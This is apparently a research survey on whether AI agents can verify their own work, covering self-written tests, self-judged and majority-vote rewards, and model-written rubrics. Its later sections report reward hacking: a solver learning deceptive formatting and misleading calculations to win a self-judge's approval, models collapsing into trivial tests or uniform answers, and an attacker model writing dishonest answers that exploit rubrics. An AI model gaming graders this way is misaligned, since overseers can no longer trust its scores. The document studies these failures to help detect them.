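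The hidden comparison may not account for all of the improvement. In a smaller test with four models and equal numbers of proposed programs, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent used its own tests to decide whether to keep the previous version, and 15.4 with the hidden comparison. Most of the gain in that test therefore came from being able to go back to the previous version, which OpenSkill can't do. In the larger test, where the numbers of proposed programs were not equal, the hidden comparison had the higher average for all five models with results for both methods, though scores varied widely between runs.

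Repeated checking also gives each wrong answer more chances to pass. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a model answered questions about medical images, a new session judged each answer, and the model saw the verdict before answering again. Depending on the model, the judge accepted a wrong answer at least once within five turns in 75.9% to 98.5% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. If the turns were independent, that would mean a false acceptance rate of about 25% to 57% per turn. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by up to 17.2 points.

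### Loops that also consult the hidden grader

CoEvoSkills and reSolve have verifiers much like OpenSkill's, but both systems also use the hidden grader while writing the skill. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes reSolve.

| | OpenSkill | CoEvoSkills | reSolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier sees | task, input and output files, facts from the web | task, input and output files, background documents | task, finished skill, output files |
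| Tests | one suite, repaired and extended between rounds | one suite, made harder after a failure by the grader | a new suite for each candidate |
| When the grader runs | at the end | each time all self-written tests pass, up to 5 times | on every candidate, up to 12 times |
| What a failing verdict triggers | nothing | harder tests and further revision | further search |

#### CoEvoSkills

In CoEvoSkills, by Zhang and colleagues, the tests stay fixed while the agent revises its skill to pass them. Once the skill passes, a new run uses it in a clean environment, and the hidden grader checks the result. If the result fails, the agent and the verifier continue without being told why.

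The published averages imply that the grader rejected about 63% of the candidates that had passed every self-written test. The system consulted the grader an average of 2.4 times per task on 85 tasks, or about 204 times, and only after a candidate had passed all of its own tests. The grader ended the loop with a full pass on 75 tasks, so it rejected about 129 of the 204 candidates. Some of these rejections may have occurred because the new run did not reproduce the original result.

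In the orbital period task, the verifier made both kinds of error. It first accepted a period that was not precise enough. After the grader had failed the agent twice, the verifier expanded its suite from 15 to 22 tests. It then compared the agent's answer of 3.24156 days with its own estimate of 3.24158 and rejected the answer, although the agent had used the more accurate method.

Even so, the self-written tests seem to have helped a great deal with revision:

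| Version of CoEvoSkills | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.1% |
| Grader's verdicts without self-written tests | 41.1% |
| Background documents only, no skill writing | 42.4% |
| No skill or background documents | 30.6% |

A pass-or-fail verdict from the grader did not help on its own, because the agent could not tell what to fix. The self-written tests gave specific feedback, some of which was useful even though the test suites were poor at determining whether a whole candidate was correct. However, the version without self-written tests had only five chances to revise, while the full system could also make up to 15 repairs based on its tests. The version without the tests also ran only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent that had self-written tests but no grader verdicts.

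OpenSkill comes closest to that case. It scored much lower with the same model, at 43.6%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. CoEvoSkills starts with background documents that alone raise the score by 12 points. Its agent and verifier don't see the real grader's scores, but it stops as soon as a skill passes that grader, which also determines its final score. If no skill passes, it keeps the version the grader scored highest.

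#### reSolve

In reSolve, the agent writes four candidate skills, and a fresh agent uses each one in a new environment. The verifier then writes tests for the results. If none of the candidates passes the hidden grader, the system keeps the two that pass the largest share of their own tests and creates two revisions of each. It repeats this step once, for a maximum of 12 candidates. The system uses the grader's verdict only to decide whether to continue the search, and all the feedback for revisions comes from the self-written tests.

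Liu and colleagues tested reSolve with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 86 tasks. The full system scored 74.9%, and it scored 66.0% without the ranking by self-written tests, a difference of 8.9 points with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Revisions could still use the descriptions of failed tests, so the difference measures only the effect of using the tests to choose candidates.

But another form of selection inflates the 74.9%. The agent starts from a skill that people wrote for the benchmark, and the reported result for each task comes from whichever skill, this one or reSolve's own, did better in three graded runs. If two skills each had a 50% chance of passing any run, picking the better set of three runs would give an average pass rate of about 66%. In the actual results, reSolve's skills fully passed 169 of 258 runs (65.5%), the human-written skills passed 148 (57.4%), and the reported combination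 passed 188 (72.9%).

The reduced versions may not have used the same rule of keeping the better result. When reSolve followed a single line of revisions instead of keeping several candidates, it scored 59.4%, slightly below the 60.1% of the human-written skills, which should not happen under that rule. If the version without ranking also lacked the rule, its 66.0% should be compared with the score of reSolve's own skills, which was probably only a few points higher. Ranking would then add much less than 8.9 points.

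Liu and colleagues do not treat the test score as an estimate of the grader's score, partly because each candidate faces different tests. They also warn that a wider search could favor candidates that exploit weaknesses in the tests.

In their repeated runs, giving the same skill to a fresh agent changed its score on 20 of 85 tasks (23.5%). Similar variation could account for some of OpenSkill's apparent false acceptances.

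### Why revised candidates lead to more false acceptances

Audits on fixed candidates mostly found the opposite. In VerifierBench, model-written verifiers accepted only 21% to 70% of correct candidates but rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, also found that such verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct work, when the agent delivers a working verifier. OpenSkill's tests were an exception, accepting 80% of correct candidates but rejecting only 42% of wrong ones.

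A likely explanation is that OpenSkill's candidates had already gone through revision until they passed, or until the agent ran out of attempts. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared fixed and revised candidates under the same conditions. An invented example shows how it could work. Suppose 50 of 100 first drafts are correct, and the tests are right about 80% of both the correct and the wrong drafts. The agent revises the 50 drafts that the tests reject:

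- Of the 40 wrong ones, 10 become correct and pass, 20 pass but are still wrong, and 10 never pass.
- Of the 10 correct ones, 8 pass after harmless changes and 2 never pass.

| | First drafts | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, tests pass | 40 | 58 |
| Correct, tests fail | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong, tests pass | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong, tests fail | 40 | 10 |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 75% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 3% |

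The tests haven't changed, but they now accept most of the wrong candidates and almost all of the correct ones, so a pass has become weak evidence that a candidate is correct. Revision still helped in this example, raising the number of correct candidates from 50 to 60, so a high false acceptance rate after revision doesn't mean that the loop failed.

Several other differences could produce the same contrast. SkillsBench's grader requires every test to pass, and nearly half of OpenSkill's false acceptances were near misses. OpenSkill's verifier is also given the output files before it writes its tests and can repair broken tests between rounds, so it is less likely to reject work for an unexpected format. In VerifierBench, most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything, which a revision loop would probably expose. Wrong candidates in an audit can also be easy to spot.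 Those in *Veritas* include empty patches and runs with the last database change removed, while OpenSkill's are a strong model's best attempts.

#### The closest existing comparison

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, separated patches that passed a self-written test on the first try from those that passed only after revision. They used 449 software issues and allowed up to 15 rounds of revision. The table shows how many of the passing patches were still wrong.

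| Model | Passed at first | Passed only after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 wrong (21.8%) | 14 of 22 wrong (63.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 wrong (33.0%) | 13 of 22 wrong (59.1%) |

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The revised patches are all for issues where the first draft failed the test, and these issues are probably harder. A lower success rate on them would reduce precision even if revision had no effect on the tests' reliability. The model could also change the test instead of the patch, though it usually changed the patch.

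When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, without seeing the test or other debugging information, the share of wrong patches was still 57% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. The problem therefore doesn't seem to depend on reading the test and writing code to fit it. The issues may be difficult, or the model may be trying repeatedly until something passes. Each condition had only 14 to 22 revised patches, too few to tell these causes apart.

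For Claude, revision produced a net gain of five resolved issues, a smaller improvement than the table suggests. Eight of the revised patches were correct, but one of them replaced a first draft that was already correct, and revision broke two other correct patches.

#### An experiment that could test the explanation

A better experiment would use the same tasks and tests before and after revision. For each task, a model would write several drafts, and separate sessions would write two test suites, A and B. The model would revise its drafts using only suite A. Researchers would then run both suites and the hidden grader on every draft and final version.

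If revision causes the extra false acceptances, the two suites should accept wrong drafts about equally often, but suite A should accept many more of the wrong final versions than suite B. This difference would probably underestimate the effect, because both suites could contain the same misreading of the task. If the strict grader is the main cause, false acceptances should already be common among the drafts and should become much rarer if passing most of the hidden tests counted as success. A control group that revised its drafts without test results would show how much the extra work alone changes the error rates.

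## Training a model on rewards from its own tests

Training a model on rewards from its own tests means that a faulty test can change the programs and tests the model writes for other tasks, whereas a faulty test used only to revise a candidate can spoil only that candidate. Most of the reinforcement learning methods in this section compare several attempts at the same task, then make those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

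### How ZeroCoder works

ZeroCoder, by Fan and colleagues, trains a single model to write both programs and tests. The label-free version uses no trusted tests or reference programs. It starts with 5,000 problems from APPS and works as follows:

1. Before training, the model writes programs and tests for every problem. ZeroCoder keeps a problem only if at least two programs pass different, non-empty sets of tests. This removes problems on which every program would get the same reward. About 1,000 to 1,400 problems remain, depending on the model.
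2. During training, the model writes eight programs and eight tests for a problem.
3. ZeroCoder runs every program on every test, which gives a passing matrix.
4. A selector (MaxPass, CodeT or B4) picks a consensus group from the matrix. These are the programs that the selector's rule treats as correct.
5. Each program in the group gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
6. ZeroCoder picks one program from the group at random and uses it to score the tests. A test gets 1 point if this program passes it. ZeroCoder also makes altered copies of the program, each with a small deliberate fault, and adds up to 1 point for the share of copies that fail the test. This maximum rises to 1.5 points by the end of training. A test that can't run loses 1 point.
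7. The model updates its program writing in one step and its test writing in the next.

Suppose the task is to find the second-largest distinct value in a list, and there are 12 altered copies. Early in training, the test [1, 2, 3] → 2 might catch 3 of them and score 1.25, while [5, 5, 3] → 3 might catch 9 and score 1.75. A test that checks only whether the function returns something would score 1.

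Under the published formula, a wrong test that every program fails would get full credit for catching the altered copies. The software probably excludes such tests, because the smallest untrained model's tests caught just 3% of the altered copies on LiveCodeBench, even though only 17.5% of those tests were correct.

### The results with small models

The table shows the average share of programming problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved after each kind of training.

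| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Programs only, with tests written once before training | 31.1% |
| Programs only, with tests written during training | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 35.1% |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3% |
| ZeroCoder with B4, two settings of the priors | 36.3% and 39.8% |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 42.2% |
| Trusted tests and reference programs for all problems | 43.2% |

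Fan and colleagues report changes in performance as relative percentages. Training the model only to write programs lowered performance by 10.4% with tests written once and by 5.2% with tests written during training. Training it to write both programs and tests raised performance by up to 14.5% without labels and by 21.6% with ten labelled problems.

Fan and colleagues attribute the two losses to a tester that did not improve along with the programs. But these runs also used a stricter reward, given only to programs that passed every test. About 84% of the untrained model's tests on LiveCodeBench were correct. If errors were independent, a set of eight tests would be entirely correct only 26% of the time. Otherwise, a correct program would usually receive no reward. A run with an untrained tester and ZeroCoder's own selection rule would distinguish between the two explanations.

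The gain of 14.5% comes from the best of four label-free runs. A user would need a trusted grader to identify that run. On average, the four runs solved 36.9% of the problems, a relative gain of about 6%.

Chance may also account for some of the differences. When Fan and colleagues added direct rewards on ten labelled problems to the better B4 setting, its score fell from 39.8% to 37.1%. Correct labels should not make a model worse, so two runs can probably differ by a few points by chance.

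Without labels, the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 30.4% to at most 34.6% and from 18.0% to at most 20.2%, respectively. Qwen2.5-1.5B's tests improved far more than its programs. The share of its tests that were correct on LiveCodeBench rose from 17.5% to between 65% and 71%. Fan and colleagues had too little computing power to try models above 7 billion parameters.

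Hu and colleagues describe training without trusted tests as less competitive in practice, citing an earlier method called Absolute Zero. They prefer to refine programs and tests without changing the model.

### Selector drift

When a selector picks a wrong program for a user, it gets one answer wrong. During training, picking a wrong program also makes the model more likely to write that program again. If so many programs share a mistake that CodeT ranks them above the correct ones, they get the reward and become more common, which makes CodeT even more likely to pick them next time.

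A fixed rule can also become less accurate as the model changes, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. B4's priors, for example, assume certain error rates, and training changes these rates. At several points in training, Fan and colleagues ran the official tests on the programs that each selector had chosen for 300 training problems. With fixed selectors, the share of chosen programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose.

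Their remedy, Dynamic B4, adjusts the priors before every training step. The model writes new programs and tests for ten labelled problems, and B4 chooses a program for each problem under 80 different settings of its priors. Dynamic B4 then uses the setting that chose a correct program most often. This adjustment takes only 2% of each training step's time, while running the programs and their altered copies takes more than 80%.

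Ten problems allow only 11 possible scores, so many of the 80 settings probably tie, and a lead of one or two problems could easily be chance. Ten labels are enough to rule out very poor settings but not to identify the best one reliably. Ruling out the poor settings seems to be enough, because sets of 50 and 100 labelled problems gave similar results.

Each of the ten problems comes with a reference program and trusted tests, and the model also receives direct rewards on them. Fan and colleagues gave the fixed selectors the same rewards to check whether these explained the gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then reached at most 37.4% with a fixed selector and 42.2% with Dynamic B4. Dynamic B4 also did best on the two smaller models.

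### Collapse into trivial tests

ZeroCoder rewards tests for catching altered programs because a correct program can also pass a useless test. For example, if a test checks only whether a function returns something, the correct program will pass, but so will almost every wrong one. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding tests just because correct programs pass them encourages the model to write such tests. Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call this "permissiveness collapse" in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*.

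Without the reward for catching altered programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above the untrained model's 34.7%. Qwen3-4B fell from 35.8% to 33.3% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 21.1% to 19.2%. These runs still used the ten labelled problems, so a few labels did not make up for weak tests on all the other problems.

Trivial tests do less harm when the reward for a program doesn't depend on them. Nunez and Najafirad's method, CoVer, also trains one model to write both programs and tests, but it bases the reward for programs on whether they pass trusted tests. The table shows the average share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved across five benchmarks.

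| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| Programs only, with trusted tests | 33.5% |
| Both roles, with tests rewarded for passing all correct programs | 33.9% |
| Both roles, with CoVer's reward for tests | 35.9% |

Two runs of the full method differed by 0.6 points. With the simple reward in the third row, test writing therefore seems to have neither improved nor harmed the programs. More than half of CoVer's total gain came from ordinary training on trusted tests.

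CoVer's reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much a test's results reveal about the quality of the programs. A program's quality is the share of trusted tests it passes. Suppose four programs have qualities of 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%. If the first two pass a new test and the other two fail it, the test gets a reward of 1 bit. If all four pass, the reward is 0. A test that only the two worst programs pass also carries 1 bit of information, but CoVer sets its reward to 0 because the better programs fail it.

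This measure ignores the order of the quality scores. If every program had a different score, any test that exactly half of them passed would get 1 bit, as long as the passing half had even a slightly higher average score. Such a test might barely help in choosing the best program.

CoVer also has the model write 32 tests per problem and keeps 16, preferring those that don't duplicate another test's input or results. Using all 32 lowered the average to 34.3%.

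### How much ground truth the methods use

CoVer resembles two earlier methods, CURE by Wang and colleagues and ATGen by Li, Dai and colleagues (2025). All three use labels to train a model to write tests.

| Method | Problems with trusted tests | Problems with reference programs |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCoder, label-free | none | none |
| ZeroCoder with Dynamic B4 | 10 | 10 |
| CURE | all training problems | none |
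| CoVer | all training problems | none |
| ATGen | all training problems | all training problems |

CURE and CoVer use their trusted tests in much the same way. CoVer's results were slightly better, at 35.9% versus CURE's 34.5% for 7B models and 42.9% versus 42.1% for 14B models.

In ATGen, the model gets a faulty program and has to write a test that exposes the fault. A reference program checks the test's expected output. If that output is right and the faulty program fails the test, the model gets a further reward. Once the model can expose the fault, GPT-4o-mini writes more solutions to the same problem. If one of them passes the model's test but fails the human-written tests, it replaces the old program, so the faults become harder to find.

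With ATGen, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests that were correct and exposed the fault rose from 14.4% to 37.0%. The share still reached 34.0% without the search for harder programs, so most of the improvement came from rewards that relied on reference programs.

Li and colleagues also tried rewarding inputs that could expose a fault even when the model gave the wrong expected output. This raised the share of such inputs from 47% under the usual reward to 63%, but lowered the share of correct outputs from 66% to 45%. The share of usable tests stayed at about 30%. Earlier experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues had shown a similar split between revealing inputs and correct outputs.

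A tester trained on labeled problems can later supply rewards on unlabeled ones. Wang and colleagues report that rewards from their trained tester improved another model about as much as rewards from trusted tests did. Li and colleagues used ATGen's tests to train a 3B model, which then solved more problems than models trained with tests from two weaker testers. One of the weaker testers was an untrained 7B model, and with its tests the average reward stalled at about 0.7. Two of the three parts of this reward covered formatting and had reached their maximum, so the pass rate was only about 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that ATGen's tests can substitute for human-written ones, but they did not train a model on human-written tests for comparison.

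An earlier system for simulated robots also depended on a true score. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions as code, then trained a robot controller with each one. They measured the controllers with the true task score and started the next round from the reward function whose controller scored highest.

### Rewards from a model's own judgement

A model can also judge answers without writing tests. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on verdicts from a fixed copy of itself. The copy saw only the problem and the final answer, so persuasive explanations could not influence it.

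The first experiments used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (7 × 3) − 2 = 19. Each of four runs used a different prompt for the judge. At first, the judge rejected almost all wrong answers in every run. In three of the runs, the solver later learned to get wrong answers accepted, using tricks such as deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. The judge's rewards then no longer matched the true results, and the solver did poorly when graded by an exact checker.

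In the fourth run, which used the most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20%, the same as in training with the exact checker. Simonds and colleagues had refined this prompt to reduce false acceptances. Counting false acceptances requires knowing the correct verdicts, so someone without a checker might not have known which prompt to use.

On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose slowly during training, but the solver still improved. Simonds and colleagues then had the model write its own practice problems as well. The model's score on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee rose to 43%, which they describe as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. GPT-4o scored 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so the improvement and the lead over GPT-4o each amount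 to less than two problems.

A stronger judge helped more. With GPT-4o as judge, a 7B reasoning model improved from 50% to 67% on the exam and was still improving when Simonds and colleagues stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o was also harder to trick and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 35B model on proofs from textbooks, using rewards from a judge at a larger scale. The judge, GLM-5.2, compares each proof with a held-out reference solution, so the experiment can't show whether training without labels works for a model of that size.

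### Majority-vote rewards

With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. This method requires neither tests nor a judge.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how this training strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. If one round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of that majority answer by e^(1/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous state. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. In practice, each round achieves only part of this increase.

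They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident answers. On 22 of the problems, the model only became more certain of its first answer, right or wrong. It switched to the right answer on two problems and to a wrong answer on one.

#### Why wrong majorities can still help

Training can make the majority vote among a model's answers more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which the vote's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if training only strengthened the existing majority answers.

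The proposed explanation for why training can work despite wrong labels is that each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems. A problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong labels tend to push the model in different directions and cancel out, while correct labels push it in a shared direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

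To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some correct labels, at random or by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table compares the expected direction of training with the direction under correct labels. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they are partly opposed. Estimates can exceed 1 by chance.

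| Labels flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If a random fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the expected update to the model is 1 − 2ε times the update that correct labels would give. With 30% of labels wrong, the model still moves in the right direction on average, but only 40% as far. Errors that follow a common rule add up instead of cancelling.

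The same may apply to self-written tests, although Wilson and colleagues studied only mathematics. If a model misreads one unusual problem, the other problems in the batch would probably outweigh the error. But a model that never tests empty lists would repeat that omission across many problems, which could steadily train it to mishandle empty lists.

Correct labels still gave better results than majority-vote rewards. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a 4B model's majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. The gap was smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with correct labels.

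#### When training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote rewards at first improved a 7B mathematics model about as fast as correct labels did. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. These responses earned the full reward because all the answers to each question agreed.

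*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3B model that received the full reward for two wrong answers. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula.

Other experiments had similar results. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines for three models of up to 8B parameters. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7B model's answers increasingly agreed with each other during training without becoming more accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues tried many training settings with a 1.7B model, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

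Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with these findings. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so the errors no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues' runs may also have ended too early to reach this stage. They covered 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat and colleagues, using 16 problems per step, saw the decline begin after 6,400 to 9,600. Even in Wilson and colleagues' short runs, errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

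ZeroCoder's training was also short, with 150 steps of 32 problems each, or 4,800 problems in total. Running programs gives it information that a vote on answers lacks, but its rewards still depend on agreement among the model's own programs and tests. Only a longer run would show whether its gains last.

Rewards for confidence fail in other ways. He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetitive text. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares four confidence rewards for programming and finds that they help early in training but later risk reinforcing wrong solutions.

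#### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking the model on a small labelled set and stopping training when its accuracy peaks. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems can avoid collapse, which makes majority-vote rewards safer for adapting a model to a particular set of questions. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it, so a model can't earn the reward just by repeating the same answer to one wording.

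Another approach gives a bonus to rare answers. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a bonus of fixed strength prevents collapse if the algorithm adds it before this division, but not if it adds it after. A likely reason is that the division enlarges the majority reward as the answers become more alike. When 31 of 32 answers agree, the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the division makes the reward almost six times larger. A bonus added after the division stays the same size and has little effect.

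These safeguards keep a model from settling on one answer too early, but they can't identify the correct answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about improved voting methods, whose rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

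## Rubrics and metrics that models write for open-ended work

A rubric is the usual proxy for open-ended work such as essays or medical advice. Tests and majority votes don't suit this work because they need outputs that a program can compare, and two good answers to the same task may have hardly a sentence in common.

### From criteria to a score

The rubric writer reads the request and lists criteria, each with a weight. A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by adding the weights of the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total weight.

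Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more but charges a customer 5 euros for shipping on an order of exactly 50. A model writes this reply to the customer's complaint: "We are sorry about the charge. We ship orders above 50 euros free. Banks do not let us refund shipping, but here is a voucher for 1 euro."

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that orders of 50 euros or more ship free | 4 | met |
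| Apologises for the charge | 2 | met |
| Offers to put the mistake right | 2 | met |
| Blames the customer | −2 | avoided |

The score is (4 + 2 + 2 + 2)/10, or 100%, although the reply is poor. Three separate errors make this possible:

- **Judge error:** The judge accepted "above 50 euros", which excludes the customer's own order.
- **Vague criterion:** "Put the mistake right" doesn't say that the customer should get the 5 euros back.
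- **Missing criterion:** Nothing in the rubric penalises the false claim about banks.

A more careful judge would correct only the judge error, which would lower the score to 60%. Fixing the other two requires a better rubric.

### What counts as the hidden grader

Open-ended work has no test file that can grade it, so the hidden grader is whatever judgment the researchers treat as final and keep from the model writing the rubric. This may be a set of known preferences between answers, a rubric written by experts, or the opinion of stronger models. Even when experts write the criteria, a model usually applies them, so when the hidden grader disagrees with the model-written rubric, the hidden grader may be wrong.

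Changing the final grader can shift the scores without changing the ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from another model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Two weaker graders also produced the same ranking. One read only the agent's account of its work, and the other compared the code with the task description without a reference solution. But their scores ranged only from 0.90 to 1.00, so they would be of little use for deciding whether a single piece of work is good enough.

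### Answers written to exploit a rubric

*ImpossibleRubrics* contains 169 tasks in which a question presses for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. For each task, a hidden certificate lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
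3. Claude Haiku 4.5 applies the rubric to this answer and to an honest answer prepared in advance.
4. Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task is to estimate the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents include no prevention trials, so they can't support any number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the absence of trials as a probability of 0.0% and gave full marks for that figure. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge followed the rubric correctly, but the criterion was wrong.

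On the 150 tasks common to all eleven rubric writers, the attacker exploited 8% of Opus 5's rubrics, the lowest rate, and 26% of GPT-5.4-mini's, the highest. Rates ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 hard tasks, but high rates are expected there because the researchers chose tasks on which the attacker had already exploited the rubrics of at least two of three reference models. Three Claude models' rubrics failed mostly when the evidence was too thin for a conclusion (52% to 60% of such tasks) or when sources conflicted (16% to 24%). The attacker never exploited their rubrics on questions with a false premise.

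Detailed criteria didn't reliably protect a rubric against dishonest answers. A generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least that often. The researchers suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which claims to make. Rubrics based on the certificates failed on none of the 45 hard tasks, which suggests that good rubrics are possible for these tasks. But the researchers also used the certificates to determine which answers were dishonest, so the comparison favours these rubrics.

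Of 2,100 recorded attacks, 522 produced dishonest answers that violated the certificate, and 514 of those scored at least as high as the honest answer. The differences between rubric writers therefore come almost entirely from how often their rubrics led the attacker to write a dishonest answer.

Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends partly on chance. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of them on 27 tasks. Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence lowered three models' failure rates from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

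The failure rates depend heavily on the model that checks the certificate. For one set of 45 rubrics, the researchers kept the attacking answers and their scores fixed and changed only this checker. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two checkers flagged every answer that Opus flagged, but this doesn't show which of the three was right about the rest.

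#### The same test without an attacker

Rubrics did much better with answers not written to exploit them. A Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the best was selected using an Opus rubric. The selected answer was dishonest on 27.8% of the tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice.

On five of the 18 tasks, all five answers were dishonest, and these tasks account for the whole 27.8%. The rubric picked an honest answer on each of the other 13. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a rubric can be good at choosing among ordinary answers and still be unsafe as a target for optimisation.

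### How scores diverge during training

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit a rubric without being told to. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. The rubrics came from a collection that models had generated using reference answers as well as the requests.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics but did not influence training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

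| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, tracked the panel's score. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last measurement, when it reached 0.316.

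Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- The answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements (36.0%).
- The judge gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out (34.6%).
- The answer covered the right topic but did not make the required claim (29.4%).

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were almost the same. Splitting criteria with several requirements might therefore help both judges. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a related error, in which a grader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the rubric's structure but had false central claims.

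#### A stopping signal without another judge

A panel of three strong models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probability the model assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. A shrinking difference suggests that the model has learned to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them.

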